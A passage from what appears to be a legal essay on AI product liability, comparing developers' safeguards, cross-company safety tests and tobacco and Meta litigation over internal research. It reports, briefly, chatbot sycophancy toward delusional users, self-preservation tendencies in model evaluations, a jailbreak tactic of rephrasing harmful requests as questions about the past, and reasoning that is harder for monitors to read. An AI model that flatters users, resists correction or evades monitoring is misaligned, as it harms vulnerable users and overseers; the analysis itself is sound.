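*Kim* concerned only strict liability. In a negligence case, a company may argue that it was careful because it followed the practices of other careful companies, although under *The T.J. Hooper* that argument is not decisive. If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service, and so not subject to strict product liability, it will find it easier to argue that other chatbots had the same weaknesses. The plaintiffs could reply by naming precautions that other developers took. Ramakrishnan would go further than current law and penalize a developer for omitting a precaution that a rival took.

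### When two AI products are comparable

Kim's comparison between pickups and SUVs was reasonable because both can skid, and one company made both. AI products can differ in more ways.

Whether a competitor's safeguard suits another product depends partly on the models' capabilities and the products' users. A safeguard that relies on a model to judge its own conversations may fail in a small model, and a weak model may not need protection against sophisticated hacking. A children's tutoring app can refuse to discuss sex, but a general chatbot that did the same couldn't help a nurse with questions about sexual health.

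Scale affects any safeguard that depends on people. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1.2 million of its users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A rival with 100,000 users and the same rate would have 150, and could have a counsellor read all of those users' conversations. OpenAI would say that it couldn't do the same, and its stronger argument is that it could not find and train enough counsellors. Cost is a weaker argument because the number of cases per user is the same, so if both companies earn about the same from each user, OpenAI can afford proportionately more counsellors. Price also matters, because a company that charges $200 a month can spend more on checking each conversation than one that gives its product away.

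The way people access a model can make a safeguard impossible. A developer can monitor conversations and suspend accounts when people use the model through its own app. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Self-assessment is therefore poor evidence against a company that releases open-weight models, unless the plaintiff argues that it should not have released the weights.

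### The complaint over Grok's images

The ChatGPT complaints mostly compare OpenAI's conduct with its own copyright refusals, earlier rules or earlier models. The plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. x.AI Corp.*, filed in federal court in California in March 2026, compare Elon Musk's company xAI more directly with its competitors. The three anonymous plaintiffs allege that xAI's Grok models turned real photographs of them as minors into sexual images, and that xAI omitted basic precautions that other leading developers use to stop their image models from producing such pictures.

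Image generators are easy to compare because each turns a request into an image. If several rivals block sexual images of real people, the plaintiffs have evidence that blocking them is feasible and customary. The missing safeguard is also more directly linked to the injury than in the suicide cases, because a filter that blocked the request would have prevented the image.

To win at trial, the plaintiffs would still have to identify particular filters and show how often they work. xAI could answer that rivals' filters also let some images through, or that they block lawful pictures that adults want. The second argument seems weak where the filter would stop sexual images of children. xAI could also argue that someone determined to make the images would have used another program, which is harder for the plaintiffs to answer. The plaintiffs would need evidence about how that person behaved,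 such as whether Grok was the first tool they tried.

### Character.AI's restrictions on minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day for those users. It would also introduce age checks. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company was already defending several lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's.

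This would be strong evidence against another company that offers teenagers an artificial friend. The products and users are similar, and the other company could hardly claim that such a business can't operate without teenagers. The restriction also comes close to establishing causation, since a child can't come to harm in a chat they can't open. But the announcement of a ban doesn't show how well it works, so a plaintiff would need to know how often the checks fail. If half of all minors could get past them by lying about their age, the ban might have made no difference to a particular child.

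Character.AI's ban shows that the safeguard was feasible, whatever the company's motive. The competitor would probably say that Character.AI acted because of lawsuits and regulators' questions, so its decision reveals little about good design. This objection has some force, because Kruger valued competitors' choices as the product of research and experience. But a company under legal pressure can still be right about the danger.

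OpenAI would have a better answer, because Adam Raine began using ChatGPT mostly for schoolwork, and excluding every teenager would take away a useful product along with a dangerous one. The Raines could propose something narrower, such as blocking emotional role-play for minors, but Character.AI's ban would then be less direct evidence. The ban also came more than seven months after their son died, so they would need to show that adequate age checks were available by early 2025.

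How a plaintiff can use Character.AI's ban as evidence depends on whom they sue. Garcia's son died before the company imposed the ban, so against Character.AI it is a subsequent remedial measure, and Rule 407 would have limited its use. Federal courts have generally held that the rule does not cover measures taken by non-defendants. A plaintiff suing a competitor could therefore use the ban to prove negligence, even if it came after the injury, provided the judge thinks it helps show what was possible earlier.

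### A chatbot that can end the conversation

Michael Lines argues that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. A competitor's product could give him a closer example than OpenAI's copyright refusals. On 15 August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer apps, after which the user can't send new messages in that conversation.

*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explained that Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models. Protecting users was not its main purpose. In tests, Claude had shown a consistent aversion to harmful requests and a tendency to end abusive conversations when it could. Anthropic reserved the feature for extreme cases in which several attempts to redirect the user have failed, and for users who ask Claude to end the chat. *Claude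 models can now end conversations with abusive users*, published by The Decoder, reported that Claude kept talking when a reporter tried to trigger the feature.

The feature proves that a chatbot can end a conversation on its own judgment. OpenAI would answer that Anthropic told Claude not to use the feature when people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The only competitor in this example had considered users like Lines and decided that Claude should keep talking to them. That decision probably helps OpenAI more than the feature helps Lines, because it supports the argument that ending a conversation would create a new danger. Anthropic also introduced the feature more than four months after Lines attempted suicide, and did not report any effect on users' safety.

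OpenAI might add that ending a chat achieves nothing because Claude's users can start another one immediately. Lines could reasonably reply that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, so forcing a user to start again might restore them. The benefit would be smaller if the chatbot remembered the earlier conversation. Claude's users can also edit an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the old conversation. Lines would therefore do better to propose a fresh start without memory and a message telling the user where to get help. But that differs from Anthropic's safeguard, so he would need separate evidence that it works.

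### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. As Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81 per cent.

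When rival products perform differently, it is usually unclear whether a safeguard or some other difference explains the result. Moonshot compared two versions of its own model, so the 9.5-point drop is fairly good evidence of what the cuts did. The method also suits models with published weights, because the developer applies it before anyone downloads them. A business attacked with the help of another company's open model could argue that the model's developer should have used the same method. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test.

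The developer could not easily claim that cutting the hacking material would have ruined its model for ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro, with that material cut, scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. However, the fair comparison is with the version of K3.1 Pro that kept the material, which might have scored higher. The cuts may also make the model less useful to people who look for security flaws in order to fix them.

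Causation is the greater difficulty for the plaintiff. If the released model can solve only tasks that the uncut version could also solve, it would solve about 89.5 per cent of them (81 ÷ 90.5), so the cuts would prevent only about one in ten successful attacks that depend on a single flaw. The cuts would prevent a larger share of attacks that require the model to exploit several flaws in a row. If success at each step were independent, they would prevent about 54 per cent of seven-step attacks (1 − (81 ÷ 90.5)⁷). That would just satisfy the civil standard, but real attackers can retry a failed step, which would reduce the effect.

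Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 per cent, so K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking even after the cuts. Someone suing Moonshot could cite this as evidence that the company knew of the danger and chose a remedy that left most of it in place. Moonshot would answer that it gave up some capability that a competitor kept, and that its model was still behind the best closed models. A developer with closed models could reply that it monitors its users, while Moonshot cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

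### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models, including GPT-4o. The same testers used the same tests on both companies' models, which avoids a common weakness of comparisons between competitors.

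Suppose someone is injured after following false medical information from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused less often and made more false statements. The plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have trained its models to admit ignorance more readily. OpenAI would reply, as it did in its report, that so many refusals make a model less useful, and that Claude's accuracy was still low when it did answer. The tests also prevented the models from using tools such as web browsing, which the injured person's version of ChatGPT may have had.

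A plaintiff suing Anthropic could cite the fact that o3 and o4-mini scored better than the Claude models at resisting jailbreaks. But OpenAI's staff checked the results by hand and concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of the gap. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the reasoning models, even allowing for those errors. Both Claude models were most vulnerable when users rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past.

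Anthropic's results help the ChatGPT plaintiffs less than they might appear to. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model except o3. But eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reported that Claude Opus 4, like GPT-4.1, tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations. OpenAI could therefore argue that its main safety-minded competitor had the same problem.

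OpenAI's own o3 may be the best comparison for these plaintiffs. OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025, too late for Lines and Adam Raine but about eleven weeks before Alice Carrier died. Her mother could argue that OpenAI should have sent vulnerable users to o3. OpenAI would say that reasoning models are slower and more expensive, and that o3 often refused fairly harmless requests.

Hearsay is also a problem. The plaintiffs can use OpenAI's report against OpenAI, but Anthropic's report is another company's statement. They could argue that OpenAI adopted at least part of it, since OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had identified areas with "room for improvement" that generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities. A judge might accept that argument for sycophancy, which OpenAI discussed specifically, but reject it for individual test scores. Having an expert repeat the tests would be safer.

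### Why system cards are hard to compare

Usually, nobody has run the same tests on both products, so a plaintiff has to compare the system cards that each company wrote about its own models. Two scores that look alike may measure different things. In the joint exercise, OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each harmful question and scored the models on the worst 10 per cent of their answers. If a model answers 18 of 20 variations safely and gives completely harmful answers to the other two, its average score is 90 per cent, but its score on OpenAI's measure is zero. If a competitor published the average, jurors could easily think its model was much safer.

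Companies also choose different thresholds for action. In 2025, OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into categories such as "High", while Anthropic assigned safeguards by numbered safety levels. A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold was not necessarily more dangerous than one that stayed below OpenAI's. One company may have been more cautious, or may have used a harder test.

The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. For their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore reflect the models' training more than the finished products. A company whose model scores badly may block most of the bad answers with a separate filter. OpenAI also tested models with some conversations that people had found while looking for weaknesses in other models.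 The models tested this way may have had different weaknesses that nobody was looking for. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, and its lawyers would certainly cite that warning.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving many models the same test. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 4.66 out of 5, which was 1.74 points higher than the worst. Closed-weight models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open-weight ones. These differences suggest that safer behaviour was possible, but the overall score combines many kinds of behaviour, and models that did well overall tended to do worse on self-preservation. Anthropic (2026) ran one set of simulations on its own models and those of five competitors to see whether they would act on their own motives or follow harmful requests. A competitor sued on the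 basis of those results would point out that Anthropic had designed the test. With either study, the plaintiff needs results for the behaviour that caused the injury, from the version of the model that the injured person used.

Even a clear description of a safeguard can help both sides in a lawsuit. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, were turning towards immediate safety work. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Someone suing another developer would cite Anthropic's use of the monitors to show that such monitoring is feasible, while the developer would cite the team's doubts about reliability to explain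 why it had waited.

The plaintiff could answer that a safeguard can be worth having as a backup, particularly as older methods weaken. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also noted OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A company that knew this and still relied only on reading its models' reasoning would look less careful.

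The caveat does more damage to the plaintiff's case on causation. Suppose a monitor catches 30 per cent of dangerous actions and costs very little. Under the Hand formula, a careful company might well have to use it. But on that figure alone, the monitor would probably have missed the action that injured the plaintiff. If the plaintiff were suing Anthropic, the argument would be about reliance. The statement shows that Anthropic knew its monitors could miss things, so Anthropic would need to show what other safeguards it had in place when they did.

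## Internal research as trial evidence at Liggett and Meta

Companies rarely publish everything they know, but plaintiffs can use discovery to obtain unpublished studies. Such studies have mattered in two long legal fights outside AI. Liggett, a struggling American cigarette maker, developed a cigarette that its own tests suggested was safer, but never sold it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied how its apps affected teenagers, and in March 2026 two juries that had seen some of its internal documents found against it. Liggett's research came closer than Meta's to proving that a safer design was feasible, but the judge did not let the jury decide that claim.

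### The palladium cigarette

In the 1950s the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder painted condensed cigarette smoke on the backs of mice and found that it caused tumours. Liggett hired a consulting firm, which repeated the experiment and got the same result, according to SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette*. (SourceWatch is a wiki, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages.) Liggett then began looking for a way to make the smoke less dangerous.

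James Mold, Liggett's assistant director of research, ran the project, which became known as XA. Tobacco produces some of its harmful substances because it burns incompletely, so Mold's team treated it with palladium nitrate, a catalyst that made it burn more thoroughly. Liggett spent twelve years and $15 million on the work, according to SourceWatch's *Project XA*.

Smoke from the treated tobacco caused fewer tumours on mice. Lawrence Meyer, an outside lawyer for Liggett from 1974 to 1986, made a stronger claim when he testified for Washington State in its suit against the industry. He said XA had caused no cancerous tumours in the skin tests, according to Media Awareness Project's *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*. Skin tests on mice are only a rough guide to what happens in a smoker's lungs, and because Liggett never sold XA, nobody could find out whether people who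 smoked it would get less cancer.

Even so, this was much better evidence of feasibility than Osorio or Dixon had for the table-saw brake. The manufacturer had designed the alternative itself for its own product and had made cigarettes it believed were "of commercial quality".

### Why Liggett never sold it

Liggett's board heard a presentation on XA in January 1979, according to a US Department of Justice filing, and the company abandoned the project at about that time. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* recounts that Mold later testified the reason was fear of lawsuits. If Liggett sold a safer cigarette, it would in effect admit that its others were dangerous. SourceWatch also quotes an executive who wrote that "any domestic activity will increase risk of cancer litigation on existing products".

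Liggett's president, Kinsley Dey, however, testified that the research was meant to reduce tumours on mice and had nothing to do with human health. That seems implausible, given that Liggett, a cigarette company, spent $15 million on it.

Rivals may also have put pressure on Liggett. Meyer testified that Liggett's general counsel had told him that a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, a competitor, warned of consequences if XA went ahead. Meyer's account was second-hand, the general counsel had died in 1985, and Meyer sometimes seemed unsure whether to call the warning a threat. Cigarette makers denied that they had put avoiding liability ahead of their customers' welfare, according to Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*.

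In *Pure Smoke*, the law professor Daniel Givelber (2005) used the tobacco industry's internal documents to examine whether the threat of liability had made cigarettes more dangerous. He concluded that this threat had strongly influenced research and marketing, but that other concerns may have mattered more. Companies worried that health claims would bring federal regulation, and that advertising one brand as safer would make smokers wonder about the others. A safer cigarette would also be no use if smokers disliked it. R.J. Reynolds, which faced the same kind of lawsuits, went ahead with Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. Its lawyers had prepared arguments that being able to make Premier did not mean the company should have made it sooner.

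Liggett had an unusually strong commercial reason to sell XA, because it had once thought the cigarette would save its failing business. That makes it more plausible that Liggett dropped XA because it feared lawsuits or its rivals, although executives would also have dropped it if they had come to doubt that it would sell.

Liggett's decision casts doubt on the court's reasoning in *Ault* that a mass producer would not leave a danger in its products just to keep evidence of an improvement out of a trial. That reasoning depends on the company expecting to pay for future injuries if it does nothing. In 1979 no smoker had won damages from a cigarette company, and the companies expected jurors to blame smokers for taking a known risk. A safer cigarette would have saved Liggett little in future damages, but it could have helped everyone who had smoked the old ones sue the company.

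### Rose Cipollone and the missing proof

Rose Cipollone, from New Jersey, started smoking Liggett's Chesterfields in 1942, at 16. She switched to another Liggett brand in 1955 and to a Philip Morris brand in 1968, and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her husband, Antonio, sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard. One of his claims was that they should have sold the palladium cigarette.

After Antonio Cipollone finished presenting his evidence in April 1988, the cigarette companies asked Judge H. Lee Sarokin to end the case. In a scathing opinion about the companies, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, Sarokin (1988) found evidence that a safer design was available, that somebody could have made and sold it, and that the industry had chosen not to because it feared making an admission. He still dismissed the design claim, because Cipollone had not shown that the safer cigarette would have saved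 his wife.

His expert on this point, Dr Harris, had estimated that switching to the palladium cigarette in 1971 would have reduced Rose Cipollone's risk of lung cancer by 8 to 17 per cent. On that estimate, the switch would have spared 8 to 17 of every 100 women with her smoking history who developed lung cancer, so it probably would not have spared her. To meet the usual standard of more likely than not, the reduction would have had to exceed 50 per cent.

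The figure is small compared with the results in mice, presumably in part because she had already smoked heavily for almost thirty years by 1971. The 1971 date also favored her husband's case, since the appeals court later described the alternative as feasible only from the mid-1970s, which would have left it less time to help.

Harris had also assumed that she would have kept smoking the new cigarette. Another expert, Dr Cohen, thought she would have tried it, but could not predict whether she would have liked it enough to continue. If there was a 50 per cent chance that she would have, the estimated benefit would fall to between 4 and 8.5 per cent. Sarokin held that without evidence on whether she would have continued, the jury could only speculate.

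Cipollone's lawyers asked for a more lenient test called "lost chance". New Jersey courts used it when a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's cancer. The patient had to show that the failure increased the risk of harm and that the increased risk was a substantial factor in the harm that followed. Sarokin accepted that the same reasoning could arguably cover a manufacturer that failed to sell a safer product, but predicted that the state's highest court would not extend it that far. He required evidence that the safer product would "realistically or likely" have prevented the injury.

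The choice of test matters a good deal to anyone who relies on average results. If a single reply caused the injury, OpenAI's 39 per cent reduction in bad replies about psychosis and similar symptoms would, on its own, fail Sarokin's test but could reach a jury under a lost-chance test.

The palladium evidence still had a possible use after the design claim failed. Sarokin noted that the companies' reasons for not developing a safer cigarette might be relevant to the other claims, which included fraud and conspiracy, but the jury rejected both. It found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but put 80 per cent of the responsibility on Rose Cipollone, so the warning claim brought no damages. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken the promises about health in its advertisements. On appeal, the court in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (Becker, 1990) set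 that award aside and ordered a new trial. Nobody had appealed the ruling on the safer design. The family dropped the case in 1992.

### The 2026 trials over Facebook and Instagram

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked company documents that included research suggesting Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The leak led to lawsuits from families, school districts and states, and three of these cases reached trial in 2026.

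| Where | Main claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube negligently harmed one young woman | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages; Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico | Meta misled the public and harmed the state's children | $375 million in penalties, then $567 million for treatment and prevention; Meta said it would appeal |
| Oakland, California | Meta hid the harm to young users and collected data on children under 13 | Settlement of about $17 billion with 47 states, during the trial |

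The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, blamed the apps for addicting her in childhood and worsening her mental health problems. Federal law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

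Kaley's lawyers faced a somewhat different obstacle from Antonio Cipollone's. In his case, the court asked whether the safer cigarette would have prevented lung cancer, because a person either develops the disease or does not. Depression and anxiety vary in severity, so a jury can decide that an app made them worse even if the plaintiff would have been unhappy without it. The verdict in Kaley's case also rested on negligence. That is encouraging for the people suing OpenAI, because they may lose their product liability claims if the court treats ChatGPT as a service.

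New Mexico's case against Meta shows why a state may need less proof than an injured person. The state accused Meta of misleading the public, and the jury decided that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A state can win on that theory by comparing what a company knew with what it said, without having to prove that a particular feature would have protected a particular child.

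In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added the second sum and ordered Meta to keep improving its methods for estimating users' ages. He did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, because he thought that might conflict with the First Amendment and the federal protection for platforms, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

The Oakland trial ended in a settlement in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify. Meta agreed to set a firm daily time limit for children, stop push notifications during school hours and restrict features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated Press, 2026). The $17 billion payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. An appeals court had ruled earlier in August that Meta and other companies must face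 more than 3,000 further suits, so the settlement did not end the litigation (*US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Studies of harm and tests of safer features

In 1961 a Liggett report described certain ingredients in cigarettes as "cancer-causing", which helped to prove that the company knew of a danger. The palladium research was evidence that Liggett could have done something about it. Meta's internal research can also be divided into evidence that the company knew of a danger and evidence that it could have acted.

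Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020, tested whether Facebook harmed its users. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, which became public through a court filing in November 2025. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed, and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would feel better after giving it up. This criticism is fair, since participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook.

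Mercury compared using Facebook with not using it, so even if the finding was sound, it does not identify a safer version of Facebook. A plaintiff who proposed no Facebook as the alternative design would have the same problem as one who proposed whisky without alcohol. The study is more useful for showing that Meta had reason to investigate further or to warn people.

Instagram's experiment with hiding "like" counts, called Project Daisy, tested a safer feature. The states alleged that it had reduced how often users compared themselves unfavourably with others. But according to a slide that employees showed Zuckerberg in 2020, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following year, the change had not affected overall measures of well-being. Both accounts could be accurate. In 2021 Instagram let users choose to hide the counts instead of hiding them for everyone.

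Daisy is better proof of feasibility than any of the published papers on sycophancy, because Meta tested the change on real users of its product. It is weaker proof of causation, because if hiding the counts did not measurably improve well-being on average, a plaintiff would need other evidence that hiding them would have helped her.

Meta also considered making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily find and contact them. According to the plaintiffs' filing in the federal suits, researchers recommended this in 2019, and the company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta introduced private accounts for new users under 16 in 2021 and extended the policy to most teenagers in 2024. These documents contain the manufacturer's own estimate of how much business it would lose by adopting the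 alternative, which Dixon's expert could not supply. They would help someone whom an adult stranger had approached on Instagram in 2020, but would do little for Kaley, whose complaint was that she could not stop using it.

The Los Angeles jurors also heard that in 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and that some employees wanted to make the ban permanent because of the possible effect on girls. Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters, although Instagram would not make or recommend any itself. He testified that the evidence of harm was not strong enough to justify restricting what people could express. Meta could hardly say that the ban was impractical, since it had already been in force, so the disagreement was about whether it would do enough good.

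Jurors also heard about Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. That undermines any argument by Meta that parents could have solved the problem with the tools it gave them. It is as much a problem for a plaintiff who proposes better parental controls as a safer design, although the August settlement includes them.

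The time limits and other changes in the settlement could become useful evidence against other platforms once Meta has had them in place for a while. According to AP, the agreement ties Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. That reduces the problem table-saw makers faced, where the first company to adopt a safeguard pays for it and gives plaintiffs evidence against the rest.

### Whether litigation changed Meta's research

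Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted their work on children's safety in virtual reality. They said Meta tightened its control after the Haugen leak, with lawyers screening, editing and sometimes blocking studies. The documents they gave Congress included advice to involve lawyers in sensitive research, which can make communications legally privileged, and to avoid describing anything as illegal.

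Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that his manager ordered the recording and written notes of the teenager's account deleted.

Meta said that the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022 on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being.

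That number is good evidence that Meta did not stop such research altogether, but it is of little help in judging how much the lawyers restricted the research. Approving 180 studies would suggest few restrictions if researchers had proposed 190, but not if they had proposed 600. The lawyers may also have removed questions from studies before approving them.

A month after the hearing, a ruling in the District of Columbia's suit against Meta provided more direct evidence of motive. Communications between lawyers and their clients are normally confidential, but not if the client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied that exception to some of Meta's communications. She found that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit parts of their work on harm to teenagers to reduce Meta's potential liability. Meta answered that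 these were routine and appropriate legal discussions, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

Williams was deciding whether the District could see the communications, not whether Meta had committed fraud, but her finding connects particular advice to fear of liability, which the Senate testimony alone does not. A company that tightens control over research after an embarrassing leak may be as worried about newspapers, Congress or regulators as about lawsuits. The wave of suits over young users cannot have caused Meta to end Project Mercury, because Meta ended it in 2020, before those suits and Haugen's leak.

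Measuring the effect of litigation would require records of the studies that Meta's researchers proposed before and after the suits began, and of what happened to each. A comparison with a similar company that faced fewer suits would also help. Without this evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that fear of liability changed some of Meta's research, but not to say how much, or whether Meta studied fewer dangers overall. The whistleblowers worked on virtual reality, so Instagram's researchers may have had a different experience.

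### Research that nobody does

Liggett and Meta kept their results secret only for a time. Mold described XA to a jury about nine years after Liggett abandoned it, and Project Mercury came out after five years. Delay can still be worth a lot to a company, because claims may expire and people may keep buying the product. But when the research comes out, the concealment becomes part of the case, as it did in New Mexico. The lawyers' advice can also come out, as Williams's ruling shows.

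Other cigarette companies avoided this risk by not doing the research. At a conference at American Tobacco in 1966, a company lawyer told scientists that if they repeated Wynder's mouse tests, plaintiffs would say the company had admitted such tests meant something. The company studied the chemistry and physics of smoke and left its effects on health to others. R.J. Reynolds began animal research in 1965, in a laboratory known as the "mouse house", but closed the laboratory in 1970. One of its scientists explained the closure by saying "ignorance is bliss", while the company said that an industry research council could do the work more efficiently. In 1985 Reynolds's lawyers, worried about the completed experiments, commissioned a 191-page review of them.

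Givelber found the American Tobacco memorandum among documents that litigation had made public. Discovery thus eventually showed why the company had not done the experiments, but it could not establish what the results would have been.

A plaintiff can argue that the failure to investigate was itself negligent, and Sarokin thought the *Cipollone* jury could reasonably find that it was. As with any failure to test, it is hard to prove what the research would have shown and that the company would have acted on it. Outside scientists can often provide evidence of what it would have shown about a product's harms, as they did when they linked smoking to cancer without the industry's help. They are much less likely to have evidence that a safer version was feasible, because few people outside a cigarette company would spend $15 million developing a cigarette.

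The same is broadly true of chatbots. Researchers can replay conversations through GPT-4o and count its harmful replies, as Moore and colleagues did in *DelusionEval*, so outsiders could still learn how the model behaves even though OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update. But only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o with a published remedy, and if it never did, there is no result to obtain in discovery.

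Avoiding research can also hurt the company at trial. Givelber points out that even an inconclusive study would have let a cigarette maker tell the jury that it had tried to find the truth. The harm is greater in a California product liability case, because a company that never tested an alternative will have little evidence to justify its design under *Barker*.

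## AI companies' publishing record: whether liability leads them to publish less or adopt more

In 1966, an American Tobacco lawyer warned scientists against mouse tests. He was responding to an incentive that most manufacturers face, because a study that finds a danger may save customers' lives but also gives injured people evidence to show a jury. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face the same incentive in an especially worrying form. Other scholars think that lawsuits bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, or that a developer's best protection in court is an extensive record of safety work. AI companies have withheld some research, but it is much harder to show that they did so for fear of liability.

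### Why a company might prefer not to know

Testing a product and reporting its dangers can damage a company's reputation even if nobody sues. According to Ramakrishnan, liability adds two risks. The research may help a plaintiff prove causation. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which may persuade a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct.

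The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the need to prove causation gives manufacturers a legal reason not to test their chemicals. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness must prove that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has tested the chemical, the plaintiff will probably lose, however dangerous it is.

Anyone can test a chatbot by talking to it, which weakens the parallel. But some evidence exists only if the developer collects it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If hackers use the model through the developer's own service, victims may be able to prove from its logs which model the hackers used. If the hackers run a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove whose model it was. Publishing the weights therefore makes the developer less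 likely to have to pay for misuse, even though it makes misuse more likely.

Federal agencies can demand reports from makers of cars, chemicals and household products and order recalls, which gives those companies a reason to test that offsets this incentive. AI developers have no comparable regulator, and disclosure statutes have only begun to fill the gap. The missing knowledge would also be harder to replace in AI, because a few companies hold so much of the expertise and data.

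This argument describes incentives and does not measure how often companies give in to them. Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest doesn't explain everything AI companies do, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Why a company might want a thick file

Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer in *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI claims "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". A company needs records of its tests to make that argument convincingly, so the prospect of a negligence suit gives it some reason to test its models.

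It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to support safety work. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that matching or exceeding best practice will improve the company's chances in court, roughly the opposite of what American Tobacco's scientists were told.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that documentation protects responsible developers. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear power, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. They also cite aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires developers to document a program throughout its life. In their view, this requirement helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

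Comparisons with aviation and nuclear power are less helpful than they look. An aviation company can't gain an advantage by failing to keep safety records, because regulators check them. US law limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, so a damaging document is less likely to ruin them. AI developers have no such limit and much less supervision.

A developer could also keep records without publishing them, showing its file to an insurer, and to a jury if it had to, but to no one else. Even a thick file may leave out what matters. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 while practising the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

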